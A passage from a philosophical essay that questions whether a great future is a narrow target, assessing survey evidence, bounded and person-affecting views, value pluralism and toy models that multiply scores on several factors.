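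The answers were not very stable, though. When Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms, people thought it good for new happy people to exist even if they would be less happy than the current average. About a quarter of those who judged happy populations agreed with this but then preferred the population without such people in the concrete cases. David Reinstein summarised two expert evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of academic work. He called the research a strong start but thought it needed follow-up before anyone could be reasonably confident about what people in general believe.

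### How much the loss of a good future matters

Other experiments concern the bottom of Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, where extinction counts as zero. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted another of Parfit's thought experiments. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. People who think mainly about the deaths should choose the first difference, and those who think mainly about humanity's lost future should choose the second.

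Some participants saw only the descriptions. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. Another group read that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, "better than today in every conceivable way". The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

| Participants | Bare description | Reminder of the long-term future | Promise of utopia |
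|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to preventing extinction | 86% | not tested | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues recruited the last group through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and only 65 of its members gave the expected ranking. A critic who suspects a small circle with unusual priorities would predict the gap between them and the public. But the gap shrinks a great deal when everyone imagines the same excellent future, so much of the disagreement seems to come from how people picture extinction rather than from what they value.

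The promise of utopia may not explain the whole change. Participants who read it also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the bare description did not mention. Some of them may have been responding to that loss as well as to the loss of happy people.

Schubert and colleagues measured how people compare a good future with none. The narrow-target view concerns how close a good future comes to the best feasible one, which these answers don't show. Someone who values the promised utopia at 0.8 and someone who values it at 0.0001 can both think that losing it forever is worse than losing four fifths of the people now alive.

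In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people in China and two groups of 185 and 251 in the United States. About 70% of the Chinese participants thought that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, as did 69% and 66% of the two American groups. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of each group thought it would be neither good nor bad. Among the reasons for thinking it bad, participants endorsed the loss of all human progress as one of the strongest, which is hard to explain if people care only about pleasure and pain.

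Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, well above participants' median estimates of the actual risk (5% and 15%). A totalist who expected an enormous and happy future would presumably give a far lower figure. In a later experiment with 568 Americans, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching participants to multiply an outcome's likelihood by its value, but this didn't change how participants ranked extinction against other problems. People may have had practical reasons for their priorities, such as doubts about what governments can achieve, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how much they think a future is worth.

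### How high people's standards are

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a survey that seems at first to show that people are very hard to please. He collected the most appealing descriptions of utopia he could find, added some of his own and had several hundred people rate them online. No description averaged as high as 4 out of 5.

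In the best-scoring description, people can do whatever they want so long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, everyone can afford what they want, and everyone is happy and has strong friendships. This is quite close to common-sense utopia. A defender of the narrow-target view could point out that ordinary people, too, find something missing in such a world.

However, a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that a future is 80% as good as the best feasible one. Someone might rate a description 3 out of 5 and still refuse any gamble that put such a world at risk. Karnofsky also explains the low scores differently. He thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, uniform because a short description can't convey many ways of living, and alien because they leave out much of what we value in our own lives. If he is right, people were reacting to the descriptions and might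 have been delighted with the worlds themselves.

In political philosophy, 58.0% of PhilPapers Survey respondents favoured non-ideal theory, which starts from the injustices of actual societies, and 32.4% favoured ideal theory, which works out what a fully just society would be like. This suggests that many philosophers would sympathise with the doubt about using the best future as a guide. But a philosopher who thinks we should work on nearby injustices may still believe that every realistic future falls far short of the best.

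To measure how easygoing people are, researchers would have to ask for their break-even chance in the gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. None of the 100 PhilPapers questions does this, and neither do the experiments by Caviola and colleagues or by Schubert and colleagues. The question would be hard to ask fairly. If researchers described the best future in detail, people might turn down the gamble because that future sounded unpleasant, as Karnofsky's utopias did to many of his respondents. If they didn't describe it, each participant would be gambling on a different imagined future.

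The writers at Forethought have informally reported an intuition in favour of the guaranteed utopia. If most people share it, the critics' strongest evidence about public opinion would come from a question that these surveys didn't include.

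## Do bounded and person-affecting views make a great future easy to reach?

Anyone who prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future must think that value levels off somewhere. On bounded views it does, because value can't exceed a fixed amount however large or splendid a civilisation becomes. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy, and that only a view with an odd combination of features makes a great future easy to reach.

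Suppose that x units of flourishing are worth f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/3). One unit is then worth 0.28, five units 0.81 and ten units 0.96, and no quantity is worth more than 1. If ten units were the most that humanity could achieve, a civilisation with five would still have 84% of the best feasible value.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view caps the total value of everything that exists. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations, and humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Humanity therefore affects only a short stretch of the curve relating flourishing to value, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Within that stretch, twice as much flourishing adds about twice as much value, so the view is nearly linear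 in practice.

This argument works for some curves but not others. It works for x/(x + 3), which also has a ceiling of 1. If nothing else exists, ten units are worth 1.23 times as much as five. If the rest of the universe already contains a million units, adding ten is worth almost exactly twice as much as adding five, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect.

With 1 − e^(−x/3), however, adding x units to a background of B units raises the total value by e^(−B/3) × (1 − e^(−x/3)). The background shrinks every contribution by the same factor, so ten units are still worth only 1.19 times as much as five. Each future therefore achieves the same fraction of the best future's value as it would in an otherwise empty universe. A bounded value function becomes roughly linear in practice only if humanity's contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and being small compared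 with the universe doesn't guarantee that.

An easygoing person could adopt the exponential curve, but it assigns alarmingly low values to bad futures. If humanity's contribution were −30 units, its value on this curve would be about −22,000, on a scale where nothing is worth more than 1. A 1 in 20,000 chance of such a future would make humanity's survival worse than extinction, even if every other possible future were the best one.

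As with the average view, the argument for near-linearity depends on there being aliens, because too few animals have lived on Earth. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, on deliberately low assumptions, that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They also quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10³² century-long human lives, which is over a hundred trillion times as many. So if we are alone, an upper limit on the universe's value practically limits how much value humanity can add.

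### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Someone who doubts that distant aliens matter to how well our future goes can apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes compared with extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, and on this view only what we do inside the bubble counts. The ceiling also has to be low for a great future to be easy to reach. If we replaced the 3 in the formula with 3 billion, five and ten units would both lie on the nearly straight start of the curve, and ten would again be worth about twice as much as five.

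Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) raise the main objection in *On the desire to make a difference*. They study people who want to make a difference but dislike the risk of making none. In one of their examples, a coin toss and the agent's choice together determine how good the world is. The 25 in the table stands for any number above 20.

| Choice | Value of the world if heads | Value of the world if tails |
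|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Both options give an even chance of a world worth 10. The other half of the time, A gives a world worth 20 and B a world worth 25, so B is better for the world. B stochastically dominates A, meaning it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 25. If we apply 1 − e^(−x/3) to these differences, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.50. B would still score below A if we replaced the 25 with a billion, because the function never exceeds 1 and B has an even chance of making no difference.

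Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't express pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better for the world. They don't call the preferences morally inappropriate, and they consider whether a wish for a meaningful life might explain them. Someone could reply that they only meant to judge how well human history goes, not to rank whole universes. They would then have to accept that an option can be better for human history just because it makes humanity's own contribution safer, even though it is worse overall.

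Their other objection is weaker when applied to humanity as a whole. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both take the risky project, exactly one will succeed. Each dislikes the risk of achieving nothing, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do the harm twice, when they could have saved four lives and done no harm. In a note, Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that this can't happen within a group whose members care about the difference they make together. A ceiling on humanity's joint contribution applies to the difference we make together, so this problem could arise only between us and other civilisations. But Greaves and colleagues also ask why the group should be just Rio and Renzo and not all agents, and we could ask the same about humanity.

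### How bads can spoil a large future

So far the example has included only goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to account for bads, such as lives of suffering. Under separate aggregation, we apply the curve to the goods and the bads separately, then subtract the result for the bads from the result for the goods. Under joint aggregation, we subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the curve to what remains.

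| Future | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods and 1 bad | f(10) − f(1) = 0.68 | f(9) = 0.95 |
| 5 goods and no bads | f(5) = 0.81 | f(5) = 0.81 |

The two methods rank these futures in opposite orders. Under separate aggregation, the last five goods add little value because the goods are already near their ceiling, while the single bad falls on the steep part of its own curve and subtracts a lot.

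Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation the more natural method, and they argue that it makes a view extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose that common-sense utopia, which fills one star system, is at least halfway to the ceiling on goods, and that bads count as heavily as goods. Suppose also that a civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads. Its goods are worth almost 1, the ceiling, but its bads use a star system's worth of resources and are worth −0.5 or worse. The total is below 0.5, so the future isn't mostly-great. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

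The suffering is a minute share of the future, but there is still a great deal of it. In the example, it is as bad as common-sense utopia is good, which could mean a hundred billion people living in misery at any time. Thinking that this seriously damages a future isn't obviously obsessive, although losing half the value of 10²² flourishing star systems is a very large loss.

The size of the civilisation also matters. Suppose one star system of pure flourishing is worth 0.5, so that s of them are worth 1 − 2^(−s), and a civilisation always devotes 1% of its resources to bads.

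| Star systems settled | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Under separate aggregation, this civilisation does very well with ten star systems and is worth almost nothing with a thousand. The danger on this view is growing without getting rid of the bads, whereas on linear views the great failure was staying small. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people will probably settle other star systems if humanity survives, so they can still call the view fussy about the future in general. But the view doesn't support giving common-sense utopia a low rating, because their argument starts by assuming that common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the ceiling.

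The result may be weaker still, because futures are measured against the best feasible one. If almost every future contained some bads, the best feasible future would too, and more futures would reach half its value.

We could widen the target by limiting how much bads can lower a world's value, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider any meaningful lower limit implausible. Suppose that a world contains 30 units of bads and no goods. Under separate aggregation with our original formula, another thousand units of bads would lower its value by only 0.00005, while a single unit of good would raise it by 0.28. On this view, adding a thousand units of misery along with one unit of happiness would therefore make the world better. If we instead remove the limit and let each unit of bads lower the value by a third of a point, which is the slope at the start of the curve, three units of bads cancel out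 any amount of good, and the target becomes even narrower.

### The easygoing view that remains

Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that a view is probably easygoing if it puts a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes and subtracts bads from goods before applying that ceiling. Even a future with a significant fraction of bads could be mostly-great on such a view. But they argue that such views are "quite a narrow slice of all possible views" and face serious objections.

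Moorhouse and MacAskill call one of these scale-tipping. Suppose that it takes N goods to balance one bad, and that common-sense utopia is a near-best future. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods would then balance exactly, making it no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make this whole future near-best, even though it would still contain a million galaxies of bads. They find it strange that such a small change in the balance could have such a large effect.

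This result is strange, but a totalist has little basis for objecting to most of it. Totalism also implies that the balanced galaxies are no better than extinction, and that adding the utopia makes the whole exactly as good as the utopia alone. The bounded view differs only in giving that utopia a high fraction of the best future's value, which the easygoing person believed from the start. If the horror of a million galaxies bothers us, we have a reason to reject netting goods against bads altogether, and therefore to reject totalism, the view that produces the smallest fractions.

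The other objection is that the view may favour extinction. If value is bounded above but not below, the worst futures can be far worse than the best ones are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a worst feasible future worth −10,000. Then any chance of that future above one in 10,001 would make humanity's survival worse than extinction, even if every other outcome were the best feasible one. In a note to the collected edition, MacAskill adds that the view might not favour extinction if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos and do worse. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants humanity to survive. But someone could think survival is a terrible gamble and still place common-sense utopia near the top, so the objection doesn't show that good futures are far from the best.

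The phrase "narrow slice" doesn't describe how many people hold the view. If we count possible formulas, totalism is narrower still, since it is one exact rule among infinitely many ways of turning welfare into value. A view that requires several features can also be common if those features tend to occur together in people's thinking. In their conclusion, Moorhouse and MacAskill refer to a narrow slice of plausible views, so their argument depends on their objections rather than on the count.

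People who prefer the guaranteed utopia to the gamble may well have something like this easygoing view in mind. Few of them would probably change their answer on learning that happy aliens fill distant galaxies, though they should if their ceiling applied to the whole universe and the curve were like x/(x + 3). It is much less clear whether they would also let a galaxy of happiness cancel out a galaxy of misery. The answers that Caviola and colleagues collected suggest that people don't treat goods and bads alike.

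### Averages and thresholds

Some views have no explicit ceiling but still seem to make population size unimportant. On variable-value views, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a number that rises with population size towards a limit. Small populations are then judged much as a totalist would judge them, and large ones mostly by their average welfare. Considered alone, a contented society of a hundred billion could be close to the limit.

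Like the average view, these views become nearly additive when there is a large background population that our choices don't affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that they then resemble a critical-level view whose threshold is the background's average welfare. If the background is mostly small, short-lived animals, that average is probably close to zero, and the views resemble totalism. If it is mostly advanced aliens, the average could be very high, and adding people who are merely happy might make the universe worse. Tarsney and Thomas can't say in general how large the background must be for variable-value views, because that depends on how quickly the multiplier approaches its limit.

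A defender could ignore the background and count only those whom our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show how this can bring people with the same values into conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben each want the highest average welfare among people in their own future. Ann acts first and can create either someone with welfare 0, who will be dead when Ben chooses, or someone with welfare −1, who will still be alive. Ben can then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

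If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that past life and creates the one person at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the miserable person, Ben creates the three people at 5 to raise the average, and Ann gets 3.5, so she chooses this option. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, because Ann would get an average of 3.75 and Ben would avoid the creation of the miserable person. Generations who shared an easygoing view of this kind could work against one another in the same way.

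Not every view becomes additive in a large universe. One version of rank-discounted utilitarianism lines people up from worst off to best off and gives each a smaller weight than the person before. If each weight is 90% of the last, a hundred equally happy people already have more than 99.9% of the value that any number of them could have, so a larger population adds almost nothing. But Tarsney and Thomas show that when the background population is large, adding a person with an excellent life can make the world worse simply because enough people elsewhere have slightly better lives. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it "seems crazy". On this view, a great future would be easy to reach if humanity were alone, but extraordinarily hard if there were large, very happy populations elsewhere.

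Sufficientarians care mainly that everyone has enough, but a great future is still hard to reach on their view if each additional life adds value. Suppose that a welfare of 10 is enough and that anything above it counts for nothing. The people of common-sense utopia surely have enough, so discovering a more intense form of bliss wouldn't improve their world. But if each life at the threshold adds 10 to the total, the view is linear in resources, and common-sense utopia achieves only a tiny fraction of the value of the best future. Tarsney and Thomas classify sufficientarianism as a form of prioritarianism, which is additive.

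To escape this result, a sufficientarian can count only shortfalls, so that a life with enough adds nothing and a life without enough makes the world worse. Common-sense utopia then has no shortfalls, but neither does an empty world. The best feasible future and extinction are therefore equally good, and because the difference in value between them is zero, we can't express the value of other futures as a fraction of it.

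### When uncreated people are no loss

Person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, face the same difficulty. Plant (2023), reviewing MacAskill's earlier book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that most people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they ever exist depends on what we do. He doubts that we can benefit or harm people who may never exist. He connects this doubt with the intuition of neutrality, that making people happy is good but creating happy people is neutral. He thinks the book dismisses this intuition too quickly, and names Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts among the philosophers who have defended something close to it.

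If failing to create people is no loss, a society that stays around one star wastes nothing by leaving the rest of the galaxy empty. This removes the main source of the tiny fractions. But extinction several centuries from now is no loss either, if it harms nobody alive at the time. The far future then has no positive value to set the top of Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, so a person-affecting view doesn't place common-sense utopia at 0.9 on it.

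The date of the extinction therefore matters. An extinction next year would kill everyone now alive, which is bad for them, so we can measure other futures by how much better they would be for these people. Suppose that common-sense utopia would give each of them 50 more good years, and that the best feasible future would give them 500 equally good ones. Common-sense utopia would then be worth a tenth as much as the best feasible future, even if we ignore what could be done with distant galaxies. So a person-affecting view can also be demanding, if people now alive could gain a great deal from things that common-sense utopia lacks.

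Future generations raise a further problem, which Plant illustrates with a policy that leads to Bob's existence instead of Angela's. The policy doesn't make Bob better off, since he wouldn't otherwise have existed, and Angela never exists to be worse off. If only effects on particular people matter, a society that fills the future with mediocre lives when it could have had wonderful ones has lost nothing, so long as the mediocre lives are worth living. Many people can't accept this. One remedy is to say that if some people are going to exist anyway, it is better for them to be happy people. The size of the population still wouldn't matter, but the quality of people's lives would. Common-sense utopia would then be open to the complaint that its people's lives are much worse than lives could have been, but not that it is too small.

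### Futures that can't be compared

Neutrality also conflicts with completeness, the assumption that we can rank any two futures. Compare a world without Bob, one where his welfare is 5 and one where it is 9. Everyone else is equally well off in all three. If adding Bob at either level leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two worlds with Bob must be equally good. But Bob is better off when his welfare is 9 and nobody is worse off, so that world should be better. A defender of neutrality can avoid this contradiction by giving up completeness and saying that a world with Bob is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without him.

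In the notes to the collected edition, MacAskill calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leaves to further work the question of how much the argument would change without it. He mentions Erik Carlson's result that some incomplete rankings still let us say how many times better one thing is than another, so giving up completeness needn't make every fraction meaningless.

A more modest possibility is that a future's value is a range instead of a single fraction of the best feasible future's value. Suppose someone thinks a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than common-sense utopia if the chance of the best future is above 90%, worse if it is below 20%, and can't rank the two in between. For this person, common-sense utopia is worth between 0.2 and 0.9 of the best feasible future, so it is neither clearly mostly-great nor clearly not. Someone else's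 range might run from 0.0001 to 0.01, and they would be just as fussy as a person with a complete ranking. An incomplete ranking therefore broadens the target only if the range reaches high enough.

The benchmark becomes less definite too, because identifying a future at the 99.99th percentile requires ranking all possible futures. We could instead ask whether a future is unbeaten, meaning that no feasible future is better. If futures with different strengths are often impossible to compare, many could be unbeaten. Common-sense utopia probably isn't one of them, because we can always imagine the same world with the same people, each a little happier. But we can't infer from this whether common-sense utopia is only a small fraction as good as the best future.

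## Do theories with many kinds of value also set a demanding standard?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who reject totalism and hedonism can be fussy too. They suggest that even someone who cares little about how many galaxies people settle might treat a good world as a combination of happiness, autonomy, diversity and other goods, and that a world that did badly on one of them would lose most of its value. On such a view, common-sense utopia could fall far short because it might lack something that matters.

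The argument is aimed at value pluralists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), pluralists believe there are several distinct values, which we can't reduce to one another or to a single "supervalue", while monists believe there is just one. Hedonists are monists about welfare, and objective-list theorists are pluralists about it. Some pluralists also value things that don't belong to any one life, such as equality. Pluralism isn't relativism, since a pluralist can think other people's values are mistaken.

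A list of values doesn't specify how to combine them. Someone could add up friendship, knowledge and pleasure just as a hedonist adds up pleasure, so that a shortage of one wouldn't reduce what the others contribute to the total.

### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore gave a well-known reason for doubting that values simply add up. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argues that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". He calls such wholes organic. One example is awareness of a beautiful object, which Moore thinks has great value. But the object is worth little or nothing if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone can't be worth much, since we are aware of plenty of things that don't matter.

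Moore also held that a part keeps the same value whether or not it belongs to the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) represents the value of a whole made of two things as a + b + c, where a and b are their values by themselves and c is the value (or disvalue) added by combining them.

How much value is lost when one part is missing therefore depends on the size of c. Suppose that a future with both happiness and autonomy is worth 1. One pluralist might value happiness alone at 0.3, autonomy alone at 0.1 and their combination at a further 0.6. Without autonomy, the future is worth only 0.3 and is no longer mostly-great. Another pluralist might value happiness alone at 0.6, autonomy alone at 0.2 and the combination at a further 0.2, so a future without autonomy is still worth 0.6. Both believe in organic unities, but only the first thinks that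 losing autonomy removes most of the value.

Moore came closer to the idea that one loss could ruin everything when he answered Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick argued that a world without pleasure would have no value, so pleasure must be the only ultimate good. Moore replied that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true, because pleasure might be necessary for anything to have value while love or the awareness of beauty makes a world that already contains pleasure better. Losing pleasure would then destroy all the value, while losing love would destroy only what love had added, which could be a lot or a little.

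### A single blow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, makes a much bolder claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Human value has several dimensions, he argues, and the loss of just one can leave the future worthless: "A single blow and all value shatters". He adds that only some blows would do this, and describes three minds, each of which has almost all of our values but lacks one:

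- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings but not what they are about feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without having done either.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but has no consciousness with which to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

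Most pluralists would probably agree that these futures are terrible wastes. But each of them is missing something entirely, because a powerful mind lacks one aim and pursues only the others. The people of common-sense utopia, by contrast, get bored, have real friends and enjoy what they learn. Even if a world with no novelty is worthless, a world with half as much novelty as possible could still be worth nearly as much as the best.

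Yudkowsky also welcomes a much wider range of futures than his slogan suggests. He says he has no problem with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, so long as its values descend from ours. He thinks only a tiny fraction of the aims a mind could have would lead to good futures. But a large share of the futures that people with ordinary human values would create could still be good.

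Another essay, *On the fragility of values*, argues that values are fragile mainly while we are trying to define them, and fairly robust once fully specified. If a mind maximised the sum of our values and some unrelated aim, the result could still be good by our standards. This reasoning assumes that value is additive, which a believer in strong organic unities would reject. A commenter below the essay points out, without relying on that assumption, that a thing can be plentiful even though nobody is trying to maximise it, as carbon dioxide is today. A society could likewise have plenty of friendship without making it an official goal.

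Moorhouse and MacAskill use milder cases than Yudkowsky's. They suggest that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of ideal because it lacks diversity, and that a future with a wide variety of happy beings could too, if those beings were engineered to be drones and so lacked autonomy.

The case of the drones is more persuasive than that of the clones. A drone's own life may be worse because she can't direct it. A clone's life is no worse for her than it would be if everyone else were different, so any loss is in the population as a whole. A pluralist could regret that billions of wonderful lives are so alike and still refuse to risk extinction for a more varied world.

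### What a future could get wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill also list issues on which a rich and peaceful society could go wrong without anyone noticing. Several concern digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers. The table gives some of their examples and adds the opposite error where they mention only one.

| Issue | One possible error | The opposite error |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | There are few people with excellent lives, though total welfare is what matters | There are vast numbers of modest lives, though only welfare above a high threshold counts |
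| Digital beings | Humans own them and use them like any other software | They get the vote, soon outnumber humans, and distinctively human values disappear |
| Diversity | Everyone lives the same highly optimised life | People keep up variety at a great cost to welfare |
| Equality | Some live short natural lives while others live long enhanced ones | A rule of equality stops anyone from living the best lives |
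| Suffering | Society allows some suffering for the sake of autonomy, though suffering matters far more | Society gives up autonomy to remove minor suffering |
| Space | People settle everywhere and destroy places they should have left alone | People leave most of space as a nature reserve, where nobody can flourish |

On a critical-level view, a future full of happy digital beings that run briefly and then shut down might be worse than nothing, because each short life contains too little welfare to reach the threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill list other possible errors, including banning the most valuable goods, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs, and using up resources too fast because people care too little about later generations. They don't say which answers are right, but argue that often no option would produce a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

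The list shows that almost any future would be a disaster on some moral view, but not that each view counts almost every future as a disaster, because no single view objects to everything on the list. A hedonistic totalist doesn't mind identical lives or inequality in themselves. An egalitarian might not care whether the population is a billion or a trillion. To judge how demanding a particular pluralist is, we should count only the things that person values for their own sake.

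Common-sense utopia also avoids several of these errors by definition, including uniformity and widespread suffering. But its description leaves open how equal its members are and whether its digital beings have rights, so a pluralist could fairly ask for more detail before judging it.

### Five scores

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate fragility with a toy model. They score each future on several factors, drawing each score independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores to get the future's value. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03, although the average score is 0.5. A future with four scores of 1 and one of 0.01 is worth 0.01.

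In this model, the best feasible future is one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48. A mostly-great future needs at least half that, or about 0.24. Even a future that scores 0.7 on all five factors falls short, because 0.7^5 is about 0.17.

We can keep the same random scores and change only the rule for combining them. We calculated the percentages in the last column ourselves rather than taking them from the essay.

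| Value of a future | Best feasible future | Futures with at least half that value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the five scores | 1.00 | 97% |
| Average of the scores | 0.87 | 69% |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.86 | 41% |
| Lowest of the five scores | 0.75 | 10% |
| Product of the scores | 0.48 | 1.6% |

If we instead use the 99.99th percentile, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do in their definition of a best feasible future, the figures fall to 62% for the average, 35% for the geometric mean and 0.6% for the product. The product is then fussy by their suggested cut-off of 1%, and the other two are far above it.

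All five rules count five kinds of value, so pluralism alone doesn't make a view fussy. Some rules are fussier partly because they treat the goods as more complementary, meaning that each good is worth more when the others are present. Averaging lets plenty of happiness make up for a lack of knowledge. But under the geometric mean, the lowest score or the product, a future that scores zero on any one factor is worth nothing.

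The rest comes from the choice of scale. The product and the geometric mean always rank futures in the same order, because a larger number has a larger fifth root. Two people who used these rules would therefore agree about how far a single flaw lowers a future in the ranking, and would disagree only about gambles. A future that scores 0.5 on everything is worth 0.03 under the product and 0.5 under the geometric mean. Someone using the product would give it up for a one-in-ten chance of a perfect future, with extinction otherwise, while someone using the geometric mean would demand at least an even chance.

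So a pluralist can't establish the product rule by pointing out that a world without autonomy is worse than one with a little less of everything, because the geometric mean ranks those worlds the same way. Since we measure value by gambles, the pluralist also needs a reason to prefer a gamble with a high risk of extinction to a middling but decent future. That is close to what the defenders were trying to prove. Their own intuition in favour of a guaranteed common-sense utopia suggests a scale more like the geometric mean.

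### One set of decisions or many

The results also depend on the number of factors. In the same model, with the 99.9th percentile as the benchmark, about 17% of futures are mostly-great under the product rule with two factors and about 0.4% with ten. A longer list of issues makes the target look narrower, provided each item is a separate thing the person values.

The assumption that the factors are independent also matters. A society's wisdom or cruelty might affect how well it handles equality, digital beings and population size alike. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill points out that this kind of correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. If all five scores were always equal, the expected value would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, and about 13% of futures would be mostly-great. He notes that, awkwardly, a single decision-maker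 could therefore be better than many, even if slightly worse on each issue, but he also gives reasons for caution about anyone seeking that kind of power.

The model also gives each factor one score for the whole future. Suppose instead that a thousand separate communities each drew their own five scores, and that the value of the future was the average of their products. Good and bad luck would largely cancel out, so nearly every future would be worth about 0.03. The best feasible future would be worth only about 0.037, so almost all futures would be mostly-great. A defender could fairly object that these futures would still have only 3% of the value that perfect scores would bring. But Moorhouse and MacAskill define their standard relative to the best feasible future, not to perfection.

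### Futures worse than nothing

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative, so in the toy model no future, however cruel, is worse than extinction. This is hard to accept, since some of the errors on the list could fill a galaxy with suffering. Allowing negative scores alone wouldn't fix the model, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a terrible future could count as good if a second horror were added to it.

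A simple fix is to put terrible futures in a separate group with negative values. If they made up a tenth of all futures, the share of mostly-great futures on the product rule would fall only from 1.6% to about 1.5%. Leaving them out therefore makes little difference to how narrow the target is, though it matters far more for whether survival is good in expectation.

### Reasons to multiply

One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's two analogies for the product rule is individual wealth. Wealth has roughly the distribution we would expect if it were the product of several factors, and people who do well on all of them end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But this is an example of causes combining to produce something useful, and it doesn't show how friendship and knowledge combine to make a life or a world good.

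The other analogy is closer. Someone might have good relationships, a comfortable home and nearly everything else that makes a life go well, but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this person's wellbeing might be much nearer to that of an ordinary life than to the best lives today. Many people who have lived with either condition would agree.

Pain and depression, however, do much of their damage by spoiling other goods. A depressed person may take no pleasure in her friends and lose the energy to see them, so several of her scores drop at once. Pain is also bad in itself, whereas the clones' future merely lacks something good. So we can't conclude that a shortage of diversity would ruin a world as depression ruins a life. MacAskill uses chronic pain differently in a note to the collected essays. If doctors develop a quick cure for someone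 who has chronic pain but is otherwise satisfied, her life may be far from ideal while an almost ideal one is within easy reach.

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers some support for complementarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that adding pleasure to a life without changing anything else may not improve it, because the life may become unbalanced. If so, the goods in a life don't each add to its value independently. But this doesn't imply that the goods multiply, and many different balances might be excellent. A scholar with few friends and a sociable person with little interest in books can both live very good lives, which suggests that more of one good can partly make up for less of another.

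### How much is enough

Even a strict product rule is easy to satisfy if each good has a threshold beyond which more of it matters little. Suppose that scoring 0.5 on a factor is as good as scoring 1, and that below 0.5 the factor's contribution shrinks in proportion to its score. The share of mostly-great futures in the five-factor model then rises from 1.6% to about 17%. If a score of 0.2 is enough, the share is about 57%. In both cases, a score of zero on any factor would still make the future worthless.

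Some pluralists already accept something similar. John Stuart Mill held that no quantity of lower pleasures could outweigh the higher pleasures of the intellect, and James Griffin argues that we rank a certain amount of life at a very high level above any amount at a very low level. If we measure the lesser and greater goods on one scale and add them, the lesser good's contribution must level off, because otherwise enough of it would outweigh the greater good. This reasoning doesn't establish a limit for the greater good, so a pluralist could still think that friendship or understanding remains just as important however much of it we have.

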